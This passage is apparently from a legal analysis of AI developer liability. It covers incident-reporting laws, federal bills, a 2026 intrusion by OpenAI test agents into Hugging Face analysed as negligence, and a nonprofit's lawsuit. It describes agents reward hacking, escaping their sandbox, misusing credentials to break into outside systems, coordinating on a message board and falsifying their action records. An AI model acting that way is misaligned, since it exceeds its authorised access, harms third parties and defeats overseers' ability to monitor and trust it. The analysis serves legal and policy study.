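An AI developer could similarly argue that frameworks exist to manage catastrophic risks, and that the 12 deaths in the hospital attack are not a catastrophe as the statute defines one. The families could reply that the same statute treats even one death from a loss of control as a critical safety incident, so legislators were concerned about smaller disasters too. They could add that precautions against an attack that kills 50 people usually also guard against one that kills 12. The families have the better argument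 about the statute's purpose, but a court could rule for either side.

The violation must also have caused the injury, which rules out many breaches of a reporting law. A developer that reports the hospital attack a month late has broken the law, but the delay did not cause the deaths of patients who had already died. The delay could have caused injuries at a second hospital if the same model attacked it during that month and a prompt report would have led officials to warn it. Failing to publish a document on time will hardly ever cause an attack.

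A breach of the framework is much more useful to a victim. Suppose a company promises in its framework that no employee can copy the weights without a colleague's approval, but switches this control off to speed up its research. A criminal group then bribes one employee, who copies the weights alone. The company has violated the statute, and obeying it would probably have prevented the theft.

Victims' families should usually be able to use a violation of New York's act to help prove negligence, though developers would object that this lets the families sue under the act indirectly. The New York State Senate text denies any private right of action "associated with violations of this article", but it also leaves rights and remedies under existing law intact. Negligence claims existed long before the act, and using a violation to prove one element of such a claim differs from suing over the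 violation itself. Courts routinely allow this with traffic violations.

Developers will also quote a clause in the act that preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. In version B, the developer would most obviously blame the thieves. The clause does not require the court to accept that argument, and it is less detailed than the 2025 version's clause on intervening human actors.

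### Safety promises and incident reports in court

Even where a court refuses to apply negligence per se, a jury can compare what the developer did with what it had published. Companies have usually limited this kind of evidence by pointing out that their internal rules were voluntary. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), an opera-goer was hurt when another patron fell on her in the dark, and she relied partly on the opera house's own rules for ushers. New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demanded more than reasonable care.

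A framework is harder to dismiss as a voluntary internal rule, because the statute requires the developer to comply with it. A developer could still argue that a particular commitment went beyond what reasonable care required. But frameworks must also explain how the company considers national and international standards and accepted industry practice. A plaintiff's expert could compare several companies' frameworks to show that the defendant lacked a precaution that all its main competitors had adopted. People harmed by models from the SB 1047 era had no comparable set of mandatory public documents.

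This gives developers a reason to promise less. Regulators and plaintiffs can hold a company to a specific security measure it has promised, but they can do little with a promise of "appropriate protections". New York limits this tactic somewhat by requiring detail. Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. If an audit had recorded missing access controls six months before a theft, the company would have difficulty claiming it didn't know about them.

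In New York, a developer that follows its framework can still be sued for negligence. The act has no clause that makes compliance a defence, and courts don't normally read a statute as abolishing existing tort claims unless it does so clearly. Under general tort principles, a jury may treat compliance with a safety law as a sign of care but still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. That is particularly likely when the developer wrote the standard itself. Illinois legislators rejected a separate bill that would have shielded developers.

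Incident reports are a different kind of evidence because they may record what the developer knew and when. California and New York exempt them from public-records requests, and Illinois has confidential reporting channels, so the hospital could not get a copy just by asking the state. In a lawsuit, however, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and those exemptions do not by themselves stop a judge from ordering the developer to hand over its copy. New York's act does not make the reports inadmissible, and a company's own statements can generally be used as evidence against it.

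The report itself may give a plaintiff little useful evidence. New York requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Lawyers will probably draft that description with a trial in mind. The quarterly summaries of internal risks could be more revealing. If one mentioned that the model had tried to break into other computers, the developer would have difficulty arguing to a jury that the model's later attack on a hospital was unforeseeable.

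California will publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. A plaintiff could use these reports to show that a type of failure had already happened at other companies, which would help prove that it was foreseeable. The early reports may contain very few incidents, because most types of incident count only if somebody gets hurt.

### Two federal bills with wider triggers

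Two bills in Congress would require developers to report a theft of model weights even if it has not yet hurt anyone. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. It uses almost the same four categories of incident as California's law, but developers would have to report unauthorized access to weights and loss of control even without death or injury. They would have 72 hours to report to the US Department of Commerce. In version B of the test case, the 72 hours would start when the developer discovered the theft, perhaps months before the attack on the hospital.

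Without an injury requirement, the categories are very broad. Read literally, they cover an engineer opening a folder of weights without permission. The bill also does not define loss of control, although a model breaking out of a test environment seems to qualify. Officials could receive many reports of minor events, which is the best reason for the narrower state definitions. But regulators can ignore trivial reports, whereas a narrower definition could leave them unable to respond to a serious theft because nobody had to report it.

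The FRONTIER Act would also raise the penalties for failing to report. The maximum would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so a developer that hid a theft for 30 days after the deadline could owe up to $30 million. These penalties would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, drafted the other bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would cover attempted thefts of weights if the developer reasonably believes they had a credible prospect of success. It would also cover self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control, including attempts outside a testing environment. Developers would also have to report certain near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious. They would have seven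 days to report, or less for imminent dangers, and could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models the law covers, based on their capabilities and risks.

In return, Moran's bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, in a civil or criminal case, or obtaining it through a lawsuit. The same protection would cover material that the developer created solely to prepare the report. Server logs and ordinary engineering records would remain available because they exist for other reasons, and the developer could still be liable if victims proved their case from such sources. These protections should encourage franker reports than the state laws will produce, but people like the hospital's patients would lose what might be the clearest account of what went wrong.

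The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for developers, but it would protect the organisations that check their work. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. A published finding that the precautions were inadequate would be strong evidence of negligence. Victims could sue the verifier for losses from a catastrophic risk only if they proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The hospital attack may be too small to trigger this immunity, so a verifier could be easier to sue over 12 deaths than over 60.

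The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, this would bring the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal control. Laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers would survive, so the families and the hospital could still sue for negligence, but they would have to rely on breaches of the federal act instead of the state laws.

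On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the federal reporting triggers stay as broad as they were in July, the existing state definitions would be weaker, and federal law would probably preempt them. But states could replace them with stricter rules, such as a 24-hour deadline for reporting the theft of model weights. It is harder to tell whether New York's higher penalty for repeat violations is more protective, because the federal penalty is lower per violation but grows every day. The outcome may depend on whether courts compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

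Neither bill appears close to passage. In mid-September, Representative Sam Liccardo said that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor, and Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that, by 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and she was considering going ahead without him. The rewritten bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Trahan would have to reintroduce hers in a Congress that her own party controls.

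## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face as a negligence case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to. The intrusion resembles version A of the test case, except that nobody died. OpenAI has since published enough detail to go through each element of negligence.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the agents could reach a server that supplied software packages, and they used previously unknown flaws in it to get online. They then found exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users and used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software to break into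 its systems.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

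The agents were trying to pass a test that included 198 tasks no model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. Many agents had worked out the answer codes by cheating, but expected the automatic scorer to reject codes obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a code was obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

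According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests.

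Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI tools, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network started an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared their findings, and OpenAI publicly admitted its models' role on 21 July.

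### Did OpenAI take reasonable care?

OpenAI had a good reason to run the tests without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, since the filters would have kept it from measuring how well a model can hack. A court would probably accept this, but it would then expect OpenAI to contain the tests securely, as it would expect of a laboratory testing live explosives.

OpenAI argues that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out only by combining flaws nobody knew about. That is a serious defence, since reasonable care does not require a company to find every hidden defect in software it gets from a supplier. But the agents had been getting around OpenAI's restrictions for two months, as its own chronology shows:

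| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an internal team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test give themselves administrator rights on the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
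| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; responders discover the administrator-level break-in and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

A jury might forgive the slow reaction in May, when a note asking for a file could have looked like a curiosity. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had just learned that agents had taken over a server they were only supposed to download software from, and it restarted the same kind of test with a repaired version of that server. Two facts count in OpenAI's favour. It revoked credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the supplier before restarting, and the leaders handling the incident didn't know how significant the message board was. The second fact is a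 limited defence, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, and one of OpenAI's teams had seen the message board in May.

OpenAI's defence is weakest on monitoring. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many models in training, but it did not run them on these tests. Unlike a filter, a monitor works without interfering with the model, so it would not have distorted the results.

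In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring the tests would have cost $100,000 and that without it there was a 5 percent chance of an escape causing $10 million in losses. The expected loss would be $500,000, so a reasonable company would have paid for monitoring. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures, but the company already had the monitors, which suggests that the extra cost of using them was modest.

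A claimant could make a similar argument about the agents' instructions. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the standard instructions and software of its public products. OpenAI could reply that using this setup changes what the test measures, and that the agents were already instructed to use only one specified weakness in each target.

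Critics have focused on the missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the head of a security company said an agent had run "unchecked for a full weekend", though his company sells products meant to prevent that.

OpenAI has come close to agreeing. Its technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have". The second wording comes nearer to conceding breach, because "could have" concedes only that there was an opportunity. Both statements refer to the benefit of hindsight, and OpenAI's lawyers would point out that negligence is judged without it.

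OpenAI now requires monitoring on all such tests of its most capable models. Under federal and California rules of evidence, a claimant can't use a later safety improvement to prove earlier carelessness, because otherwise companies would hesitate to fix problems. Many federal courts apply the rule only to the improvement, not to the company's investigation of what went wrong, so a jury could still hear OpenAI's account of the missed signals.

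### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The company could hardly have predicted that hundreds of agents would divide up the work of breaking into Hugging Face, but a court would normally ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

Described that way, the harm was much easier to foresee. AI researchers have known for years about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. About a decade ago, OpenAI itself gave the example of a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. That program couldn't hurt anyone by cheating, but a model that is good at hacking might cheat by hacking. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

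By 5 July, OpenAI also had direct evidence. Its lawyers could argue that the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own server, so an attack on a stranger was still unforeseeable. The unauthorised internet access in May makes this argument much weaker. On 13 May, an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file, and on 26 May others used six more. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the events of 26 May to the July intrusion. Hugging Face would also have to show that somebody at OpenAI noticed those events at the time or should have. If it could, that would prove OpenAI had warning of agents misusing credentials on the site they later broke into.

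Disclosures made after the intrusion can help show that later accidents were foreseeable, but not that OpenAI should have foreseen this one. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. ITPro has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted to more misbehaviour by their agents than they had first disclosed. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

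Any developer testing a capable agent now has reason to expect it to look for ways to escape the test environment, even a company such as Google or Meta, whose models played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The developer would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable, but it could still argue that a particular injury was too remote. If an agent escaped from a programming test and shut down a hospital's heating, for example, the developer might say that no earlier escape had endangered anyone's health.

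### Cause without a criminal

Factual cause is easy to prove if the careless act was letting the tests continue. If OpenAI had kept them switched off after 5 July, agents running them could not have attacked Hugging Face the following weekend.

Causation is harder to prove if the careless act was failing to monitor. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the July system might have caught less. Staff would also have had to act on the alert. On 27 June they received one, investigated it and let the test continue. OpenAI would probably not want to tell a jury that its staff would have ignored another warning, but the claimant has the burden of proof.

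Legal cause is simpler here than in version B of the test case because OpenAI started these tests itself, on its own machines, and no outside criminal intervened between the tests and the intrusion.

OpenAI could still argue that others share the blame. The supplier of the package server had sold software with serious flaws, some users had exposed their credentials, and Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses too. These failures would not normally break the chain of causation, since hacking tests exist because software has flaws, but they could reduce what OpenAI pays. In California, a claimant who was partly careless loses a corresponding share of the damages, so if Hugging Face had lost $2 million and a jury found it 20 percent responsible, it would receive $1.6 million. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has improved its alerts so that a serious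 one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's lawyers would want to know how long this took on the weekend of the attack, because a slow response could increase Hugging Face's share of the fault.

### The rule against claims for purely financial loss

Damage is the hardest element for Hugging Face to establish. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and had staff working around the clock. It has published no figure for the cost. Nobody was hurt and no machine was physically broken, so OpenAI would argue that the loss is purely economic and that negligence law does not cover it.

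The best-known American example of this rule is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and a company that had hired the ship could not use it during the repairs. The US Supreme Court refused to let that company recover its losses from the dry dock, because the propeller belonged to someone else.

Courts worry that financial losses have no natural limit. If a careless driver blocks a tunnel for a morning, thousands of people may miss meetings, sales and flights, and making the driver pay for all of it would be out of proportion to the mistake. California's Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 2019, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. It ruled that local businesses could not claim in negligence for lost customers when they had suffered no injury or property damage.

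One exception is *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), in which the same court let a restaurant sue a contractor for taking too long to renovate its premises, because the contractor could foresee exactly whose business would suffer. The court relied partly on the fact that the work was meant to benefit the restaurant, whereas OpenAI's tests were not meant to affect Hugging Face at all.

Hugging Face's better argument is that its own property was damaged. The agents entered its machines, and nobody could safely use the compromised ones until engineers had rebuilt them. That distinguishes it from a business that lost trade because somebody else's computers failed. But American courts have not agreed on whether harm to software or data counts as property damage. In a 2000 insurance case, a federal court in Arizona held that computers were physically damaged when a power cut wiped their programming. Three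 years later, a federal appeals court held in another insurance case that data and software are not tangible property.

California's Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff, and Intel sued him for trespassing on its computers. Intel lost because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor interfered with how they worked, and wasted staff time wasn't enough. Hugging Face could argue that its case is different for the machines it had to rebuild. It would have more trouble recovering the cost of checking systems that turned out to be clean, even though any responsible company would have checked them.

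Hugging Face's claim is therefore strong on breach and foreseeability but could fail because of the kind of loss it suffered. If the same agents had attacked the hospital in the test case, the evidence against OpenAI would have been much the same, and the families of the 12 dead would not have faced that problem.

The two companies have publicly described cooperation, and neither has mentioned a compensation claim or a settlement. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI's admission, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and OpenAI gave his company access to a restricted programme for using its models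 in cyber defence. Negligence requires no malice, so his remark would not stop Hugging Face from suing, but two companies that do business together may have good reasons to stay out of court. A legal nonprofit has sued over the intrusion instead.

### Outside the reporting laws

OpenAI called the intrusion unprecedented, but it did not meet the injury conditions in California's reporting law, the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Nobody was hurt, and the harm was far less than catastrophic. The New York and Illinois laws would not have changed this result.

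That leaves deception, which can be reportable without an injury. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. These were small experiments, and the agents wrote about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test does not subvert its controls. The state could answer that an agent able to falsify its records can hide anything else it does, including an attack. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The state's argument seems at least as good, although the state would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

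### What a victim could have proved without the disclosures

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, and thought the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone could download. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might still have identified it eventually, because it had recovered more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. American courts also let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from companies that may know who it is. A small firm without Hugging Face's specialists might never have identified OpenAI.

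Even if Hugging Face had known the right name, it would have had evidence of the break-in but not of OpenAI's carelessness. The message board, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the missing monitors were all internal to OpenAI. The public also depended on voluntary disclosure for simpler facts. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet given the exact date it happened.

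The METR investigation only partly fills this gap. OpenAI set the period it covered and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not assess how effective the safeguards were or how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings in May. These are the central issues in a negligence case, and almost all the public evidence on them comes from OpenAI, which would be the defendant. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes address the root cause.

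In a lawsuit, Hugging Face could demand the underlying records, such as the messages between the staff who handled the June alert. OpenAI might refuse to hand over some of the later analysis because it hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Courts do not always accept that reason. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to give customers suing it a report by its security consultants, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. Some of the agents' logs contain entries that the agents falsified, so both sides would also need experts to establish which entries a jury could trust.

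## The Hugging Face lawsuit and the defence that the AI acted alone

A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026 over the intrusion into Hugging Face. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, not of negligence. That law applies to anyone who accesses a computer knowingly and without permission. OpenAI's AI agents broke in, but nobody at the company seems to have known at the time. The court may therefore have to decide whether a company can "knowingly" break into a computer when none of its employees knew about it.

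The lawsuit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

### LASST's complaint

The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports the main allegation, that OpenAI "[k]nowingly and without permission" entered Hugging Face's systems or caused the entry. The quoted phrase comes from section 502 of the California Penal Code, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code such as a virus.

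Section 502 is a criminal law, but it also lets the owner of a computer or data sue for damages. LASST owned none of the computers in question. It has acknowledged that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, decided somebody should sue after Hugging Face indicated it would not and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company.

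LASST therefore used California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can count as "unlawful" if it violates almost any other law, so a plaintiff can rely on the computer-crime statute without owning a computer that the defendant broke into.

The plaintiff still needs standing, a personal stake that entitles it to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court held that spending staff time this way was enough if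 the organisation was protecting its existing mission and had not spent the time on the lawsuit itself.

OpenAI could reply that LASST exists to do this kind of work. Fighting an insurer takes a doctors' association away from its other services, but a group that campaigns for safer technology would probably be briefing regulators about some AI incident anyway. LASST can answer that it had planned to spend those hours on something else. The Aetna decision helps LASST, but the question is unsettled enough that the case could end on it before the court considers what OpenAI knew.

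LASST wants an injunction rather than damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, including through its agents. This largely repeats existing law, although OpenAI could be held in contempt for disobeying the order. The order also has the same weakness as LASST's case, because if agents escaped again, OpenAI could again say that it hadn't known.

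A second part of the proposed order, a ban on unfair business practices, would be more useful to LASST. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is such a practice. LASST means that OpenAI saves money by testing carelessly, while everyone else pays for extra cyber defence. A judge could find a practice unfair by weighing its harm against its benefits, without deciding whether anyone knew about the break-in. However, "unfair" is a vague standard for a judge to use in rewriting a company's testing procedures.

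An injunction prevents future harm, so LASST also has to show that the problem is likely to recur. It points to other incidents, including a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the lawsuit "completely without merit" and said the company had taken a series of actions since the incident. If those actions work, they are OpenAI's best argument against an injunction. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this yet.

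### What AB 316 forbids and what it allows

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. LASST relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Its main rule is a single sentence, and nearly every phrase in it affects this case.

The rule covers a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, and OpenAI did all three. It would also cover a company that fine-tuned someone else's model, or a dental clinic that let a chatbot give patients advice. None of them can avoid the rule by pointing to another company's role.

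The rule applies if the AI "is alleged to have caused" the harm. The plaintiff does not have to prove causation first, so a defendant cannot get a case dismissed at the start by arguing that its model acted alone.

The rule applies only if the AI is alleged to have caused harm "to the plaintiff". This is a problem for LASST because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, and the only harm LASST claims for itself is lost staff time. OpenAI could argue that its agents did not cause that loss, because LASST chose how to respond to the news. The word "plaintiff" also suggests that the rule is for civil cases, since in a criminal case the state prosecutes and the victim isn't a party.

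If these conditions are met, "it shall not be a defense" under AB 316 that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". For example, if a delivery robot runs over a pedestrian's foot, the company cannot defend itself by arguing that the robot chose its own route. AB 316 expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so the company could still argue that the pedestrian stepped in front of the robot or that a stranger had tampered with its sensors.

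Foreseeability is the most important of these because a defendant can use it to reintroduce much of the forbidden argument. A defendant can no longer argue that the model acted by itself, but it can still argue that no careful company could have predicted what the model would do, and the same engineer might testify in support of both arguments. A judge would have to tell the jury to consider the model's unpredictability only when deciding what precautions were reasonable. In OpenAI's case, the evidence from May and June would still be the main answer to the foreseeability argument.

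AB 316 matters more for causation. Without it, a developer could argue that its model's independent decision was an intervening cause, like a burglar's. The law appears to bar that argument, but a developer can still argue that its model did not carry out the attack, or that a criminal used the model to do so.

AB 316 should also prevent developers from blaming the model when a jury divides up the fault. A jury might hold a software supplier 20 percent responsible for an intrusion and the victim 10 percent. If it could also assign 40 percent to the model, nobody would have to pay that share. The law preserves arguments about the fault of other people and entities, but a model is not legally a person or an entity.

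AB 316 probably does not relieve LASST of having to prove the knowledge that the computer-crime law requires. A defence is a reason for the defendant to win even if the plaintiff has proved its whole case, and knowledge is part of the case LASST has to prove. When OpenAI says that no employee knew about the break-in, it is denying part of that case, and AB 316 does not forbid such a denial. LASST could reply that this is the forbidden defence in other words. But the legislature left the definition of the offence unchanged, and a rule about defences is unlikely to have removed the Penal Code's requirement that the defendant act "knowingly".

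### The mental states in the computer-crime laws

In the Penal Code, "knowingly" means being aware of the relevant facts, and does not require knowing that the conduct is illegal. To have acted knowingly under section 502, OpenAI's staff would have needed to know that their agents were getting into somebody else's computers.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains several offences, with different mental states for the access and the damage:

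| Federal offence | Mental state for the access | Mental state for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer without authorisation | Intentional | No damage required |
| Sending harmful code | No access required, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional |
| Unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Intentional | None |

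Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the third offence could apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. They think a prosecutor could plausibly call it reckless to switch off a powerful model's safeguards and test its hacking skills on a system with a route to the internet. They may be right, but recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers.

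The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite do not fill this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers around the country. The court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even though he had not meant to damage anything. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker had deliberately sent customers' cars a remote software update that allegedly damaged them. OpenAI, by contrast, had intended its agents to attack only the targets in the test.

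The outcome under both the California and the federal law depends on whose mental state counts. A court could treat the agents as tools and consider only the mental states of people. It could treat the agents' acts and knowledge as the company's own, as it would for employees. Or it could consider whether the company was reckless in running the test.

#### The AI as a tool

Criminal law has usually held people responsible for what they do with technology, without considering what the technology intended. Someone who uses a drone to open a window during a burglary is still the burglar. This approach works well when a person tells an agent to rob a bank. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 takes the same approach. Cohen and colleagues quote its instruction to prosecutors to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without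 authorization".

The approach works badly when nobody asked for the crime. OpenAI's engineers intended the agents to break into computers, but only ones that OpenAI was entitled to attack. Criminal law sometimes transfers a guilty intention from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one man and kills his neighbour is still guilty of murder. That rule would not apply here because there would be no guilty intention to transfer.

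LASST tries to get around this by alleging that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects, like a courier who is paid $5,000 to carry a suitcase and chooses not to open it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* notes that prosecutors can use it to establish a defendant's mental state.

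OpenAI's monitoring failures only partly fit wilful blindness. One of its teams saw agents using the internet in May, staff let the tests continue after an alert in June, and the monitors that might have shown more were not running. But forgetting to switch on a monitor is carelessness, not wilful blindness. LASST would need evidence such as a message in which a manager refused to look at the logs for fear of what they contained.

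LASST could also try to combine what different OpenAI employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, since otherwise large organisations could escape liability by dividing up information. OpenAI's employees collectively knew a good deal about escaping agents before July, but their combined knowledge does not seem to have included the attack on Hugging Face.

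#### The AI as an employee

The evidence that OpenAI acted knowingly is much stronger if the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's. LASST cites the independent investigation as showing that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". It also cites an OpenAI post about another agent that had called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". An employee who wrote that in an email before breaking into a computer would be very unlikely to convince a court that he acted unknowingly.

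American law holds a company criminally responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, usually even if the company told them not to. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to extend this rule to machines. If a company controls an AI and benefits from what it does, the AI's conduct would count as the company's.

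Contract law already does something similar. Under California's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two automated systems can form a contract that binds their owners even if no human knew about it. A supermarket whose software orders 10,000 melons can't refuse to pay just because no employee saw the order.

But legislators wrote that rule explicitly, and section 502 has no similar rule for AI. It does attribute a child's hacking to the parents in a civil suit, so OpenAI could argue that legislators would also have said so if they wanted to attribute software's conduct to its owner. A New York bill would go further than California law by letting courts presume a mental state in an AI.

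The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a sentence such as "this is hacking" may not reflect the process that produced the agent's next action. If courts treated such sentences as the company's knowledge, developers would have a reason to stop recording them or to train models not to write them. Either would deprive investigators of the records they most need.

#### The company's own recklessness

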